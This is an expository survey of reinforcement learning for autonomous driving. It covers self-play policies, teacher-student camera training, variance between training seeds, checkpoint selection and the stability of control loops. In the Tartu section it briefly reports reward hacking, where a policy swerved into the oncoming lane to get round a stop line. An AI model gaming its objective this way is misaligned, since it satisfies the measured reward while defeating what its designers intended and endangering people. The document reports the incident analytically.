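Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, report that the trained policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, which included collisions and leaving the road. But this figure comes from a self-play test, in which copies of the policy also drove the other cars, so it doesn't show how far the policy would get among people.

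### An attempt to repeat it for Tartu

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu want to put a self-play policy on a real car in their city. They followed Gigaflow's approach, using PufferDrive and a detailed map containing 436 km of Tartu's lanes. Each training episode placed 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in an area 200 metres square, along with stationary cars and pedestrians on fixed paths.

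A vehicle received a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint it reached. The penalty for a collision was C · (1 + 0.1v), where v is the vehicle's speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1 that stays fixed for the episode. At 10 metres per second and with C at 1, the penalty equalled the reward for eight waypoints. With C near 0 there was almost no penalty, which produced the reckless drivers that the others had to learn to avoid.

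Two small networks each trained for 8 to 10 days on one GPU. The simpler one completed 630 years of simulated driving. The other, a Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), runs more slowly and completed 57 years.

Both did much worse than Gigaflow on routes in the CARLA simulator. Over three sets of routes, their driving scores ranged from 17 to 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow's ranged from 92 to 99. Collisions were not the main reason, since the Transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. Sisask and colleagues went through recordings of the failures and found several other causes:

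- Wrong turns and deadlocks. The policies left the planned route in 45 per cent of scenarios, often when stopped cars blocked the way to the next waypoint. In 17 per cent they got stuck, for example facing an oncoming car with neither giving way.
- Stop signs. The reward contained no penalty for passing one, because most such lines on the Tartu map mean "give way". Of 117 violations, 62 per cent happened where no other vehicle required the car to yield, and 14 per cent were dangerous.
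- Red lights. About 84 per cent of 110 violations came from a difference in rules. CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, and the training simulator didn't.
- Reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way the designers did not intend. In the other 16 per cent of red-light violations, the policy swerved into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line, which covered only its own lane.

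The low scores are therefore partly due to differences between the training rules and CARLA's. The comparison with Gigaflow is also uneven, because Gigaflow's network was about ten times larger and had trained on CARLA's maps.

The tests of how the Transformer shares the road on the Tartu map are more worrying for a real car. In 63 scenarios, one vehicle approached a junction or roundabout on the main road while another came from a side road with a stop line. The two never collided, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. When the same policy drives both cars, any convention works as long as both follow it, so self-play alone does little to teach the policy the human one. At pedestrian crossings, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in only 39 per cent of scenarios.

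Sisask and colleagues conclude that collisions and departures from the road are still too frequent for real traffic. They also gave the policy perfect information about every nearby vehicle, which no real sensor provides.

### Planners that know only their own kind

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the same weakness more systematically with BehaviorBench, a set of driving tests that lets them swap the drivers of the other cars. They trained planners by self-play for 100 billion steps, or about 317 years at ten steps per second. The test used 1,000 recorded scenes chosen for being crowded or difficult, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic.

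The planner caused almost no collisions when copies of itself drove the other cars. It caused about ten times as many when the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and longer training brought no steady improvement. Adding reward terms for comfort and staying in lane widened the gap.

Their overall score, out of 100, combines safety, reaching the goal and driving style. The self-play planner scored 59.5 among copies of itself, 46.7 among IDM cars and 38.8 among replayed human drivers. Replayed drivers are hard for any planner because they cannot react, but IDM cars do react and are usually considered easy traffic.

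The planner trained by self-play still beat PDM, a strong rule-based planner, in the difficult scenes with every type of traffic tested, and it scored nearly twice as much as PDM among IDM cars. PDM did better in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. A combination that uses the learned policy only when PDM finds no acceptable path did better than either planner alone in nearly every test.

These planners trained with a fixed reward. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's varied rewards with narrowing the gap, though only with a very large amount of training. The Tartu policies also trained with varied rewards, but still relied too much on others to cooperate.

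### DriveRL's scores and its time on the road

Xiaomi's DriveRL starts from random weights and learns without human demonstrations. Recorded drives supply the starting scenes and the goal points, which are taken from places the recorded driver later reached, but the reward does not depend on copying that driver's path. By default, the other vehicles replay their recordings or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

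On nuPlan's tests, DriveRL did slightly better than the recorded human drives when other traffic also followed the recording:

| nuPlan test set | Recorded human drive | DriveRL | DriveRL with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.53 | 95.16 | 95.54 |
| Test14-random | 94.03 | 94.50 | 95.93 |
| Test14-hard | 85.96 | 89.97 | 91.13 |

It leads the human by 14 to 20 points when the other cars react, but that comparison is unfair to the human because the recorded human path cannot adapt to the changed traffic. The reacting cars also follow IDM, as many cars did in training. Distelzweig and colleagues found that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough for a competitive score on Val14, so the test measures little of a driver's ability to negotiate.

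The nuPlan score also does not count red-light violations. When Xiaomi's engineers added a red-light term to the reward in a separate experiment, violations fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, but all six nuPlan scores fell.

The last column of the table adds a search while the car is driving. The program draws up to 63 alternative commands from the policy and simulates five steps ahead for each of them and for the policy's preferred command. It scores each option as

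S = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V(s₅)

which is the discounted reward over the five steps plus the critic's estimate of everything after them. If a simulated drive ends in a crash, later terms count as zero. The car switches to an alternative only if its score is at least 0.03 higher. This raised the average over all six tests from 93.01 to 93.57 without retraining. The search does need a model, though, because it predicts the car's path with the bicycle model and extends the current motion of the other vehicles.

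Xiaomi has also put DriveRL on a small fleet of cars in real traffic. For this deployment, its engineers trained the policy with self-play on the company's own recordings and mixed in flawed output from real onboard sensors. On the road, separate software detects objects, maps the surroundings and supplies the goal points. *DriveZero* describes a demonstration on a crowded city street, with a video, which shows that the policy can control a real car in dense traffic. The paper doesn't give the distance driven or the number of takeovers or incidents, so readers can't estimate how often the policy fails.

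### Why cameras need a teacher

Many developers would prefer a single network that goes straight from camera images to driving. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) explain that training such a network by reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, because the simulator has to render an image for every car at every step, and realistic images are slow to render. They built a simulator called Gigapixel that draws only simple boxes, strips and spheres, and it is about 1,000 times faster than the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM.

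Running and updating the network still takes a lot of computation. Xiaomi's camera network has 338 million weights, about 60 times as many as DriveRL. The computer has to run all of them to choose each command, then work backwards through the network to calculate each update. Direct training is impractical because it would repeat this computation for billions of samples.

Teacher-student training confines the trial and error to a small network. Rowe and colleagues proceeded as follows:

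1. They trained a teacher with 2.7 million weights by self-play for 25 billion steps. It received exact positions and speeds as numbers.
2. They put the student, a camera network, in control of every vehicle in Gigapixel. At the states it reached, the simulator branched off a copy of the world in which the teacher took over.
3. They trained the student to match the path the teacher drove from there. After a mistake by the student, this path showed how to recover.
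4. They adapted the student to real cameras using pairs of real photographs and Gigapixel images of the same scene. Only the part that processes images changed, and the part that plans the path stayed fixed.

The student learns faster because every image comes with a complete path to copy, not just a reward. In a test with a small image network, the student passed a set score in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than one trained by self-play reinforcement learning. That count leaves out the teacher's 25 billion steps, but those take little compute. The full-sized students needed 150 million steps.

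Xiaomi's camera student, also called DriveZero, never drives in a simulator. DriveRL continues driving for four seconds from each of about 100,000 recorded scenes, and the student learns to produce the same path from the recorded camera images. On NAVSIM, a test based on real recordings, the student scored 94.8, the same as the human driver, and 95.3 with additional simulated scenes.

In a smaller version of the experiment, the student scored 93.92 when trained on human paths and 93.61 when trained on DriveRL's, so copying DriveRL was not an advantage in itself. The score rose to 94.41 when Xiaomi's engineers had DriveRL drive to several goals from the same scene, which recordings can't provide. They also used NAVSIM's own scoring rule to train the student to choose among its candidate paths, so a high NAVSIM score partly reflects training on that rule.

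HUGSIM is a harder test because the student's own driving affects the situations it faces next. Rowe and colleagues' best student scored 38.5 out of 100 there, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained to imitate people. Xiaomi's best scored 46.6, which is still far from reliable driving.

A student can also fail because it lacks information its teacher had. If a parked van hides a cyclist, the teacher brakes because it has the cyclist's position, but the student sees only the van and has to learn to brake for that. Gigapixel's boxes also leave out debris, weather and unusual obstacles. Training directly from images may still become practical, since *DriveZero* cites a newer system, Pictura, that uses faster rendering to run self-play on camera views.

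### When to stop training

Developers commonly watch the average reward during training and stop when the curve goes flat. Salvi and Krovi (2025), in *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation*, found that this can be much too early. They trained a policy to use camera images to steer a four-wheeled robot between two rows of cones at up to 1 metre per second. The robot turns by running its left and right wheels at different speeds, so its tyres have to skid, which is hard to simulate.

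In simulation, the training curve appeared to settle after about 5 million steps. On the robot, policies from that stage failed in sharp bends or kept stopping and starting. The robot drove stably only with policies trained for at least 15 million steps.

Salvi and Krovi report this only briefly, and they don't count failures, compare seeds or establish the cause. One plausible explanation is that the average reward depends mostly on situations that are common in the simulator, so it barely changes while the policy keeps improving in rare states, such as a late entry into a tight bend. The real robot may reach those states more often because its tyres skid differently. Whatever the cause, a developer who stops training when the reward curve is flat could save two thirds of the training time but get a policy that doesn't work on the robot. Trials on the vehicle, or in a simulator with altered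 friction and steering, are a better guide to when to stop.

### What is left of the objection

As a complaint about waiting, the objection has lost most of its force for developers who have a good simulator:

| System | Task | Training time | Simulated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folkers and colleagues | car park | under 15 hours | up to 6.6 days |
| Salvi and Krovi | robot between cones | 36 hours | 20 million steps |
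| Gigaflow | traffic | 10 days | 1.6 billion km |
| Sisask and colleagues | traffic in Tartu | 8 to 10 days | 57 or 630 years |
| DriveRL | traffic | 21 hours | up to 329 years |

Computing cost is a greater burden, but a carmaker can manage it. DriveRL trained for 21 hours on 96 GPUs, or about 2,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about 6,000 dollars at an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour. The best version of the camera student took another 600 GPU-hours, and it relied on a vision network that had already processed 1.6 billion images, counting repeats. Developers also use computing time on policies they don't keep. Salvi and Krovi trained 25 policies to compare five speeds and five waypoint spacings, which at 36 hours each would occupy their server for more than five weeks.

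Training times leave out the time people spend building the simulator. In Tartu, Sisask and colleagues had to replace the available steering angles because the cars couldn't stay aligned with the road, and limit tyre grip because the cars took bends at impossible speeds. They also had to vary how strongly each car responded to its commands, because policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA. Even then, the policy learned to drive through a gap in the stop lines at traffic lights. Delays in a real car's steering can cause further problems after transfer, including oscillation.

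All of these burdens recur with each retraining. The remedies proposed for Tartu, such as a better red-light penalty and simulated blind spots, each require another run of a week or more. If the policy takes its reward weights as inputs, a developer can change the driving style without retraining. But new weights make a new policy, so the old test results no longer apply. Search while driving can also correct some decisions without retraining.

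## Why the same training recipe yields both good and bad policies

A developer who retrains a policy with the same code, settings and simulator may get one that drives much worse than the last. Changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the noise in the commands, can cause this. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) reports 100 runs of PPO on a standard exercise, swinging a simulated pendulum upright, and about 30 of them failed.

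### A critic that learns from its own estimates

Unlike an image classifier, which trains on fixed labels, a critic trains on targets that include its own estimate of the next state's value. This is called bootstrapping. If that estimate is wrong, training passes part of the error to the critic's estimate for the previous state.

These errors push value estimates upward, because training selects the high ones. Suppose a car chooses among nine accelerations, each worth 40, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. DQN uses the highest of the nine estimates as the value of the state. The highest of the nine errors averages about 3, so DQN values the state at about 43, an excess known as value overestimation. The value of the state before it includes this excess, multiplied by the discount factor γ, plus an excess of its own. If this happened at every step,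 the excess would level off at 3/(1 − γ), which is 30 for γ = 0.9 and 300 for γ = 0.99. In practice new samples correct many of the errors, so the real excess is usually far smaller. This amplification may be why Puccetti's speed controllers sometimes diverged at high discount factors.

DDPG trains its actor towards the command the critic rates highest, rather than choosing from a list, but it too ends up favouring commands the critic overrates. Suppose the training data contain few hard swerves and the critic overrates them. The policy begins to swerve, the simulated car crashes, and the new samples lower the estimate. By then the policy has changed in other situations too, because the same weights determine all its commands.

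Each change in the policy also changes the training data. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main sources of instability. A policy that has learned to hold the centre of its lane collects few samples near the edge. Further training on centre driving can then degrade what the network had learned about the edge, and the damage stays hidden until the car drifts there again.

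### The deadly triad

The "deadly triad" is the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation (one set of weights produces the values of many states), and off-policy data (samples that the current policy did not produce). Together, these three features can make a critic's estimates grow without limit.

A textbook example needs only two states and one weight, w. The critic values state A at w and state B at 2w. A leads to B, B ends the episode, and every reward is zero, so w should be zero. Learning from the step from A to B changes w by

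Δw = α · (γ · 2w − w)

where α is the step size. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, w grows by 8 per cent per update, and after 100 updates it is about 2,200 times its starting value. Training raises A's value towards B's, but this raises B's value by twice as much, so A never catches up.

Removing any one of the three features stops the growth. If the policy produces its own data, a visit to B follows every visit to A, and the update at B, which earns nothing, cuts w by 40 per cent each time. If the critic stores the two values separately, B's value stays fixed while A's approaches it. If the critic trains on actual returns, its target is zero.

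DQN, DDPG and SAC have all three features and still train well much of the time. PPO avoids one of them by using fresh data, yet PPO was the one that failed on the pendulum, so there must be other ways for training to fail.

Policy collapse is a steep loss of quality after a period of progress, which Echevarrieta and colleagues note in both value-based and policy-based methods. Loss of plasticity is more gradual. After long training, a network may adapt to new data less readily than a fresh network would. One cause is that some units come to output zero for every input. No gradient passes through such a unit, so training can't reactivate it. A driving policy with this fault might stop improving on new roads that a network trained from scratch could learn.

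*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) uses chaos theory to show that, for some tasks, the return can be so rough a function of the weights that it has no gradient. Collecting more samples doesn't help in that case, because there is no gradient to estimate.

### One update away from failure

A policy can also score well while being one update away from much worse ones. Researchers can test for this by updating the same policy separately on many small batches of training data and measuring the return of each resulting policy. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn et al. (2023) found that popular algorithms pass through regions where one update can lead to a wide range of returns, including failures.

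In one example, SAC produced two policies with similar returns for a simulated one-legged hopper, but one had a faster, unsteady gait and was more likely to fail after a single update. Average return therefore doesn't capture differences between policies that a developer would want to know about.

### How far seeds and code change the result

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO, the forerunner of PPO, ten times on a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a difference is possible but doesn't show how often it would occur.

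Returns also depended on the code and the network size, so a paper's description of the algorithm does not fully specify the training recipe. Three implementations of TRPO, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, averaged returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the same task. Enlarging PPO's policy network to layers of 400 and 300 units lowered its average return from 2,201 to −1,180.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how this variation affects published comparisons. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a researcher with less computing power would have concluded. Most studies used 3 to 10 runs, but a reliable median score across the games required 50 to 100. Agarwal and colleagues also note that fixing the seed may not make a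 run repeatable, because GPU calculations can vary slightly.

The problem has outlasted several generations of algorithms. Tanaka and Mahmood compared four of them, with 100 runs per task on simulated control tasks scored from 0 to 1,000:

| Algorithm | Learns a model | Training steps | Width of the middle 90% of runs, as a share of the scale | Tasks, out of 48, where even a near-best run scored under 200 |
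|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | no | 10 million | 33% | 26 |
| SAC | no | 1 million | 25% | 24 |
| TD-MPC | yes | 500,000 | 11% | 17 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 500,000 | 17% | 19 |

The widths were measured at the end of training and averaged over the 21 tasks that all four algorithms could learn to some degree. None of these tasks involves driving. Image classifiers trained for comparison had widths of 5 per cent at most. The two algorithms that learn a model varied least, which supports the objection to model-free learning, although they also differ from PPO and SAC in other ways.

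### Five seeds on a racing car

Seed studies on driving are smaller. Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, trained policies for one-tenth-scale racing cars with five seeds per method. A run took less than 15 minutes and covered 2.5 million steps on 15 simulated tracks.

They show the spread between seeds as bands around the learning curves, but their race times show its size more clearly. On a simulated copy of their own track in Munich, which was not used for training, the five plain PPO policies averaged 41.9 seconds for five laps, including a five-second penalty for each crash. The policy from the best seed took 31.2 seconds, so the other four must have averaged about 44.5. On two other unfamiliar tracks, that policy was slightly slower than the average of all five.

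Trumpp and colleagues' method starts with a conventional path-following controller in charge and hands control to the network over the first quarter of training. Its policies averaged 28.9 seconds in Munich, and the best took 28.5. Starting with the conventional controller seems to have made the outcome depend much less on the seed, at least on this track. The results on the real car come from only the best of each method's five seeds.

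Published figures for driving in traffic often show little about how results vary between training seeds, even when they include a ±. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that 99.81 ± 1.53 per cent of simulated vehicles reached their goals, but the 1.53 is the variation between 10,000 traffic scenes. A standard error can also mislead, because it measures the uncertainty of an average and so shrinks as researchers add runs, even if a third of those runs fail.

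### What five good runs rule out

According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Suppose a developer trains five policies and all five are good. If a share p of all runs turns out bad, the chance of five good ones in a row is (1 − p)⁵. The largest p that still gives this result a 5 per cent chance is

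p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

At 95 per cent confidence, five good runs out of five do not rule out a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. If 30 per cent of runs fail, as on the pendulum, about one developer in six would still see five successes in five runs.

| Good runs, with no bad ones | Share of bad runs still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
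| 299 | 1% |

Running a training recipe 59 times is easy if each run takes 15 minutes. Running DriveRL's 59 times would cost about 350,000 dollars, based on the earlier estimate of 6,000 dollars per run. A carmaker could pay that, but few universities could.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Because quality rises and falls during a run, developers save checkpoints and keep the one that scores best. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 100 drives each, and every checkpoint has a true completion rate of 90 per cent. Chance alone would typically move a score about 3 points either way, and the best of the 20 would score about 95 per cent on average, so the developer would report about half the true failure rate. On 100 new drives, the same checkpoint would complete 90 per cent on average.

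Choosing the best of several seeds has the same effect, and *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can make this mistake without noticing. Agarwal and colleagues found a published ranking that depended on this kind of selection. The reported score for the CURL algorithm was the highest it reached during training, while the score for its rival, DER, was taken at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues used DER's highest score too, DER came out far ahead, and their 100 runs strongly supported it as the better algorithm.

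Real checkpoints differ in quality, so selecting among them is still worthwhile. Echevarrieta and colleagues trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each and compared three ways of picking a policy: taking the last one, taking the one with the best recent training scores, and testing checkpoints on separate episodes. They then tested each chosen policy from 500 other starting positions. The policy chosen through separate testing was better in about two thirds of comparisons with either alternative. It beat the last policy every time the last policy had lost at least three quarters of its lead over the run's average.

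Each of these tests used only five episodes, and testing added about 20 per cent to the resources used for training. Five episodes can be enough to choose a policy, but the chosen policy's score is still inflated, so the developer needs a third set of drives to measure how good the policy is.

### What each remedy repairs

Most remedies address one step in the process. To counter overestimation, SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. If the two errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 as before, the lower estimate averages about 1.1 below the true value. Underestimation does less harm, because training doesn't push the policy towards a command that the critics underrate. But both critics learn from the same samples and may overrate the same command. A larger ensemble averages out more of the random error, though it can't remove an error that all the critics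 share. REDQ uses ten critics, and a few of its runs in Frauenknecht and colleagues' driving tests still got stuck.

A target network is a slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies the value of the next state. Chen and colleagues credit it with damping fluctuations in learning. Errors in the critic's estimates take longer to affect its training targets, so new data has time to correct them.

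PPO uses clipping to reduce the risk that one large update ruins a good policy, but clipping works better for some networks than for others. In Henderson and colleagues' experiments, PPO's updates changed the policy 33.5 times as much, by a standard measure, with the large network as with the small one. Even a small update can be harmful where neighbouring policies differ sharply in performance.

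Larger batches reduce the noise in the gradient, so if the returns are noisy but the underlying gradient is sound, updates from different batches agree more closely. Larger batches don't correct a biased critic or create a gradient where none exists.

Distributional critics, the kind that H-DSAC uses, have a mixed record. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tested one with PPO, then added a penalty for kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme returns occur. They also tested Rahn et al.'s approach of trying out updates and rejecting those that lead to low returns. The table gives the standard deviation of returns after a single update, averaged over ten seeds, so lower is steadier:

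| Simulated task | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Distributional critic | Distributional critic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 |

On Walker2D, the distributional critic alone made matters worse, but the penalty cut the spread by three quarters compared with PPO. On HalfCheetah, plain PPO was the steadiest. Jabs and colleagues think this is because PPO's ordinary critic already tracked the returns well there. That explanation is tentative because it rests on only four tasks.

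The effect of normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, also depends on the algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood found that it narrowed the spread between PPO runs but left SAC's mostly unchanged or widened it. Developers therefore have to test a remedy over many seeds with their own algorithm and task.

### Why not just ship the best one?

A carmaker can reply that it needs only one good policy. If 30 per cent of training runs fail, the chance that five runs all fail is about 1 in 400. The failed runs use computing time, but their policies never reach customers. The policy that is released has fixed weights, so engineers can test it on its own, regardless of how the other runs turned out.

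This is a good reply as long as the tests can tell good policies from bad ones. Suppose 30 per cent of runs produce a bad policy, and the acceptance test passes every good policy but also lets through one bad policy in 20. The share of bad policies among those that pass is

0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) = 2.1%

The carmaker might accept that risk for a single release. But a new traffic rule, sensor or reward means retraining, and each retraining could produce a bad policy. With 12 releases a year, the chance that at least one is bad rises to about 22 per cent. If only 5 per cent of training runs were bad, the same test would leave a yearly risk of about 3 per cent. A reliable training recipe is therefore worth having even though the carmaker ships only one policy at a time.

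Instead of training from scratch, developers can continue from the released weights. Cornelisse and colleagues did this for vehicles whose goals lay behind them, a situation rare in the training data. Within 15 minutes of extra training, the share of these vehicles that reached their goals rose from 53.5 to 100 per cent, measured on the same 13 scenes used for that training. But the old test results don't apply even to slightly altered weights, since Rahn et al. showed that a single update can make a good policy fail.

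## How a trained policy can lose control of a vehicle

A policy that trained well can still cause instability in the closed loop of sensing and steering. It may keep to its lane in simulation but make a real car weave or leave the road, even if each command looks reasonable on its own.

### What stability means

Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car 10 centimetres away from the centre of its lane. The control loop is stable if a small push causes only a small deviation, and asymptotically stable if the deviation also shrinks to zero over time. Drivers want the car to return to the centre, so from here on "stable" means asymptotically stable.

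The mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in 1892 how to prove that a system is stable without calculating every path it might take. The proof needs a function V of the state that is zero at the desired state, is positive everywhere else, and always decreases as the system moves. V is like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the ball only rolls downhill, it must end up at the bottom.

For a simple example, let x be the car's sideways offset, and suppose the policy moves the car back at a speed proportional to that offset:

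x′(t) = −k · x(t)

This loop is provably stable because the function V = x² has the rate of change 2x · x′ = −2k · x², which is negative unless the car is already in the centre. If k is 4 per second, a car 10 centimetres off centre moves back at 40 centimetres per second at first and is less than 2 millimetres off after one second.

A high reward is no substitute for such a function, because the reward developers watch is an average over many drives, whereas V has to fall at every state. Suppose a good drive earns 100 and a drive that ends out of control earns 0. If one drive in 10,000 goes out of control, the average is 99.99, and developers could not distinguish the 0.01 drop from ordinary noise. The reward may not reflect an oscillation at all, since a car that weaves by 10 centimetres travels almost as far along the road as one that drives straight.

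Even a perfect critic, which predicts discounted future cost exactly, can fail as a Lyapunov function because its value can rise from one step to the next. If C(s) is the discounted future cost from state s and c is the cost of the next step, the Bellman equation gives C(s) = c + γ · C(s′), where s′ is the next state. C therefore rises whenever c is less than (1 − γ) · C(s), which is 1 per cent of C(s) when γ is 0.99.

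Training also sets no limit on the policy's local gain, which is how much the command changes for a small change in the input. Suppose a policy steers straight ahead at the lane centre and 2 degrees back towards it when the car is 10 centimetres off. The command could change evenly over that distance, by 0.2 degrees per centimetre, or it could change entirely within one centimetre, where the gain would be ten times as high. A network can have a low gain in most situations and a very high one in a few that test drives rarely reach.

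### What a delay does

On a real car, some time passes before a measurement affects the wheels. The camera has to take an image, the computer has to process it, and the steering motor has to turn the wheels. With a total delay of τ, the car responds to an old offset:

x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

This loop is stable only if kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. At that limit, the car swings from side to side in swings of constant size, so x = cos(ωt). The left side of the equation is −ω sin(ωt) and the right side is −k cos(ωt − ωτ). As the delay increases from zero, the two sides first match when ωτ = π/2 and ω = k, which gives kτ = π/2. The correction then arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The strongest correction, calculated when the car was farthest from the centre, takes effect as the car crosses the centre and pushes it out on the other side.

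With k at 4 per second, the limit is a delay of 0.39 seconds:

| Delay | kτ | What happens to the offset |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | shrinks smoothly, with 2% left after one second |
| 0.2 s | 0.8 | swings about once a second, each cycle about a twelfth the size of the last |
| 0.5 s | 2.0 | swings every 1.9 seconds, each cycle almost twice the size of the last |

With the half-second delay, a 10-centimetre swing grows to a metre in about seven seconds. A simulator without delay shows only the smooth behaviour in the first row, whatever the gain. Training in it also favours high gains, because they return the car to the centre faster. If training raised k to 40, the policy would perform better in that simulator, but the real car could tolerate a delay of only 0.04 seconds. A real car also becomes unstable more easily than the equation predicts, because the steering has to change the heading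 before the heading changes the offset, and each stage adds a lag.

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Ahn, 2019) describes a policy whose steering oscillated on a one-tenth-scale car. In simulation, the policy followed a straight line by making extreme changes in steering. On the real car, the oscillation was larger, and the car's path looked like a sine wave.

Because delays are hard to measure, Ahn retrained the policy with a new command every 200 milliseconds instead of every 35. On the real car, the retrained policy could again give commands as often as the hardware allowed, and it drove much straighter. Ahn's explanation is that less frequent feedback leads to more cautious commands.

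In a simple control loop with gain k, if the car holds each command for a time T, its offset at the end is (1 − kT) times its offset at the start, so the simulated loop becomes unstable once kT exceeds 2. With commands every 35 milliseconds, the loop is stable for gains up to 57 per second, but with commands every 200 milliseconds the limit is only 10 per second. A policy that overreacts therefore already performs badly in the simulator. The evidence from the real car is limited, though, because Ahn tested only the best of five seeds for each setting.

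Slowing the car down also helps, because k is proportional to speed if a policy sets the car's heading in proportion to its offset. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025) lowered the top speed of their one-tenth-scale car from 2 to 1.5 metres per second because network latency was delaying its steering. By the simple formula, this lets the car tolerate a third more delay. They had also penalised steering changes faster than about 17 degrees per second, because these had caused unstable driving and frequent crashes, especially on the real car. With both measures, the car overtook its opponent in 87 per cent of real attempts, about the same as in simulation, though the opponent was limited to 0.75 metres per second.

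### Jerky commands and how to smooth them

Jerky control can go unnoticed in simulation. *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Longitudinal Control Using Advantage Actor Critic*, by Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, describes policies that switch rapidly between throttle and brake. The physics of the simulated car smooths this out, so its speed looks fine and the reward stays high. In a real car, such switching would be uncomfortable and unsafe, and could damage the vehicle. Kuutti and colleagues added a layer with memory so that each command could take earlier ones into account. This made the pedal commands much smoother in ten hours of simulated motorway driving, but a few abrupt switches remained. They did not test the policy on a real car.

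Policies learn to overreact even in trivial tasks. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, set up a task in which the command moves a value directly towards a target. The best command is simply the remaining error, but standard algorithms learned something close to an on/off switch. Their remedy, called CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), subtracts two penalties from J, the quantity that training maximises:

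J_CAPS = J − λ_T · ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S · ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

The temporal penalty grows with the difference between successive commands. The spatial penalty compares the commands for a state sₜ and a slightly altered copy s̄ₜ, so it directly discourages a high local gain. The weights λ_T and λ_S set their strengths. CAPS applies the penalties only at states that come up in training, so it does not guarantee a low gain at other states.

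Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. They trained ten controllers for each version of their method and compared them with a conventional controller and with the best one from Neuroflight, an earlier learned system:

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Roughness of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, tuned | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
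| Neuroflight, best | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.3 |
| PPO, temporal penalty only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| PPO, spatial penalty only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| PPO with CAPS | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

CAPS used almost 80 per cent less current than Neuroflight, and all ten of its controllers could fly the drone. But its tracking error was almost twice as large. A car with a similar trade-off would steer more smoothly but take longer to return to the centre of its lane. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a follow-up, attributes most of the smoothing to the temporal penalty. The drone flights don't support this, since the spatial penalty alone gave smoother commands but much worse tracking. *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023) adapts CAPS to a small car that steers by camera.

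An engineer can smooth a policy's commands with a filter instead of changing the policy, but such filters average over past commands and so add delay to the control loop. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained network in their simple task, some caused overshoot and mild oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control. They suggest that the network overcompensated for a response that was absent from its training.

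### MILER on two full-size vehicles

*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher et al., 2026) tested whether a policy trained in a very simple simulator could control full-size vehicles. The policy has to avoid obstacles on paved roads, gravel and grass, with only a rough line of waypoints to follow. The simulator uses 3,800 randomly generated maps that mark each patch of ground as drivable, semi-drivable (grass, for example) or blocked. It contains no realistic images and uses the bicycle model for the car's motion.

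The policy receives an overhead view of the 60-metre square around the car, along with the waypoints, a target speed, and the car's speed, acceleration and steering. It chooses how quickly to change the acceleration and the steering rate, with five options for each, rather than setting the steering angle directly. The car therefore responds gradually even when the command changes suddenly. Training with PPO used one billion samples from more than two million episodes and took about 68 hours on one GPU.

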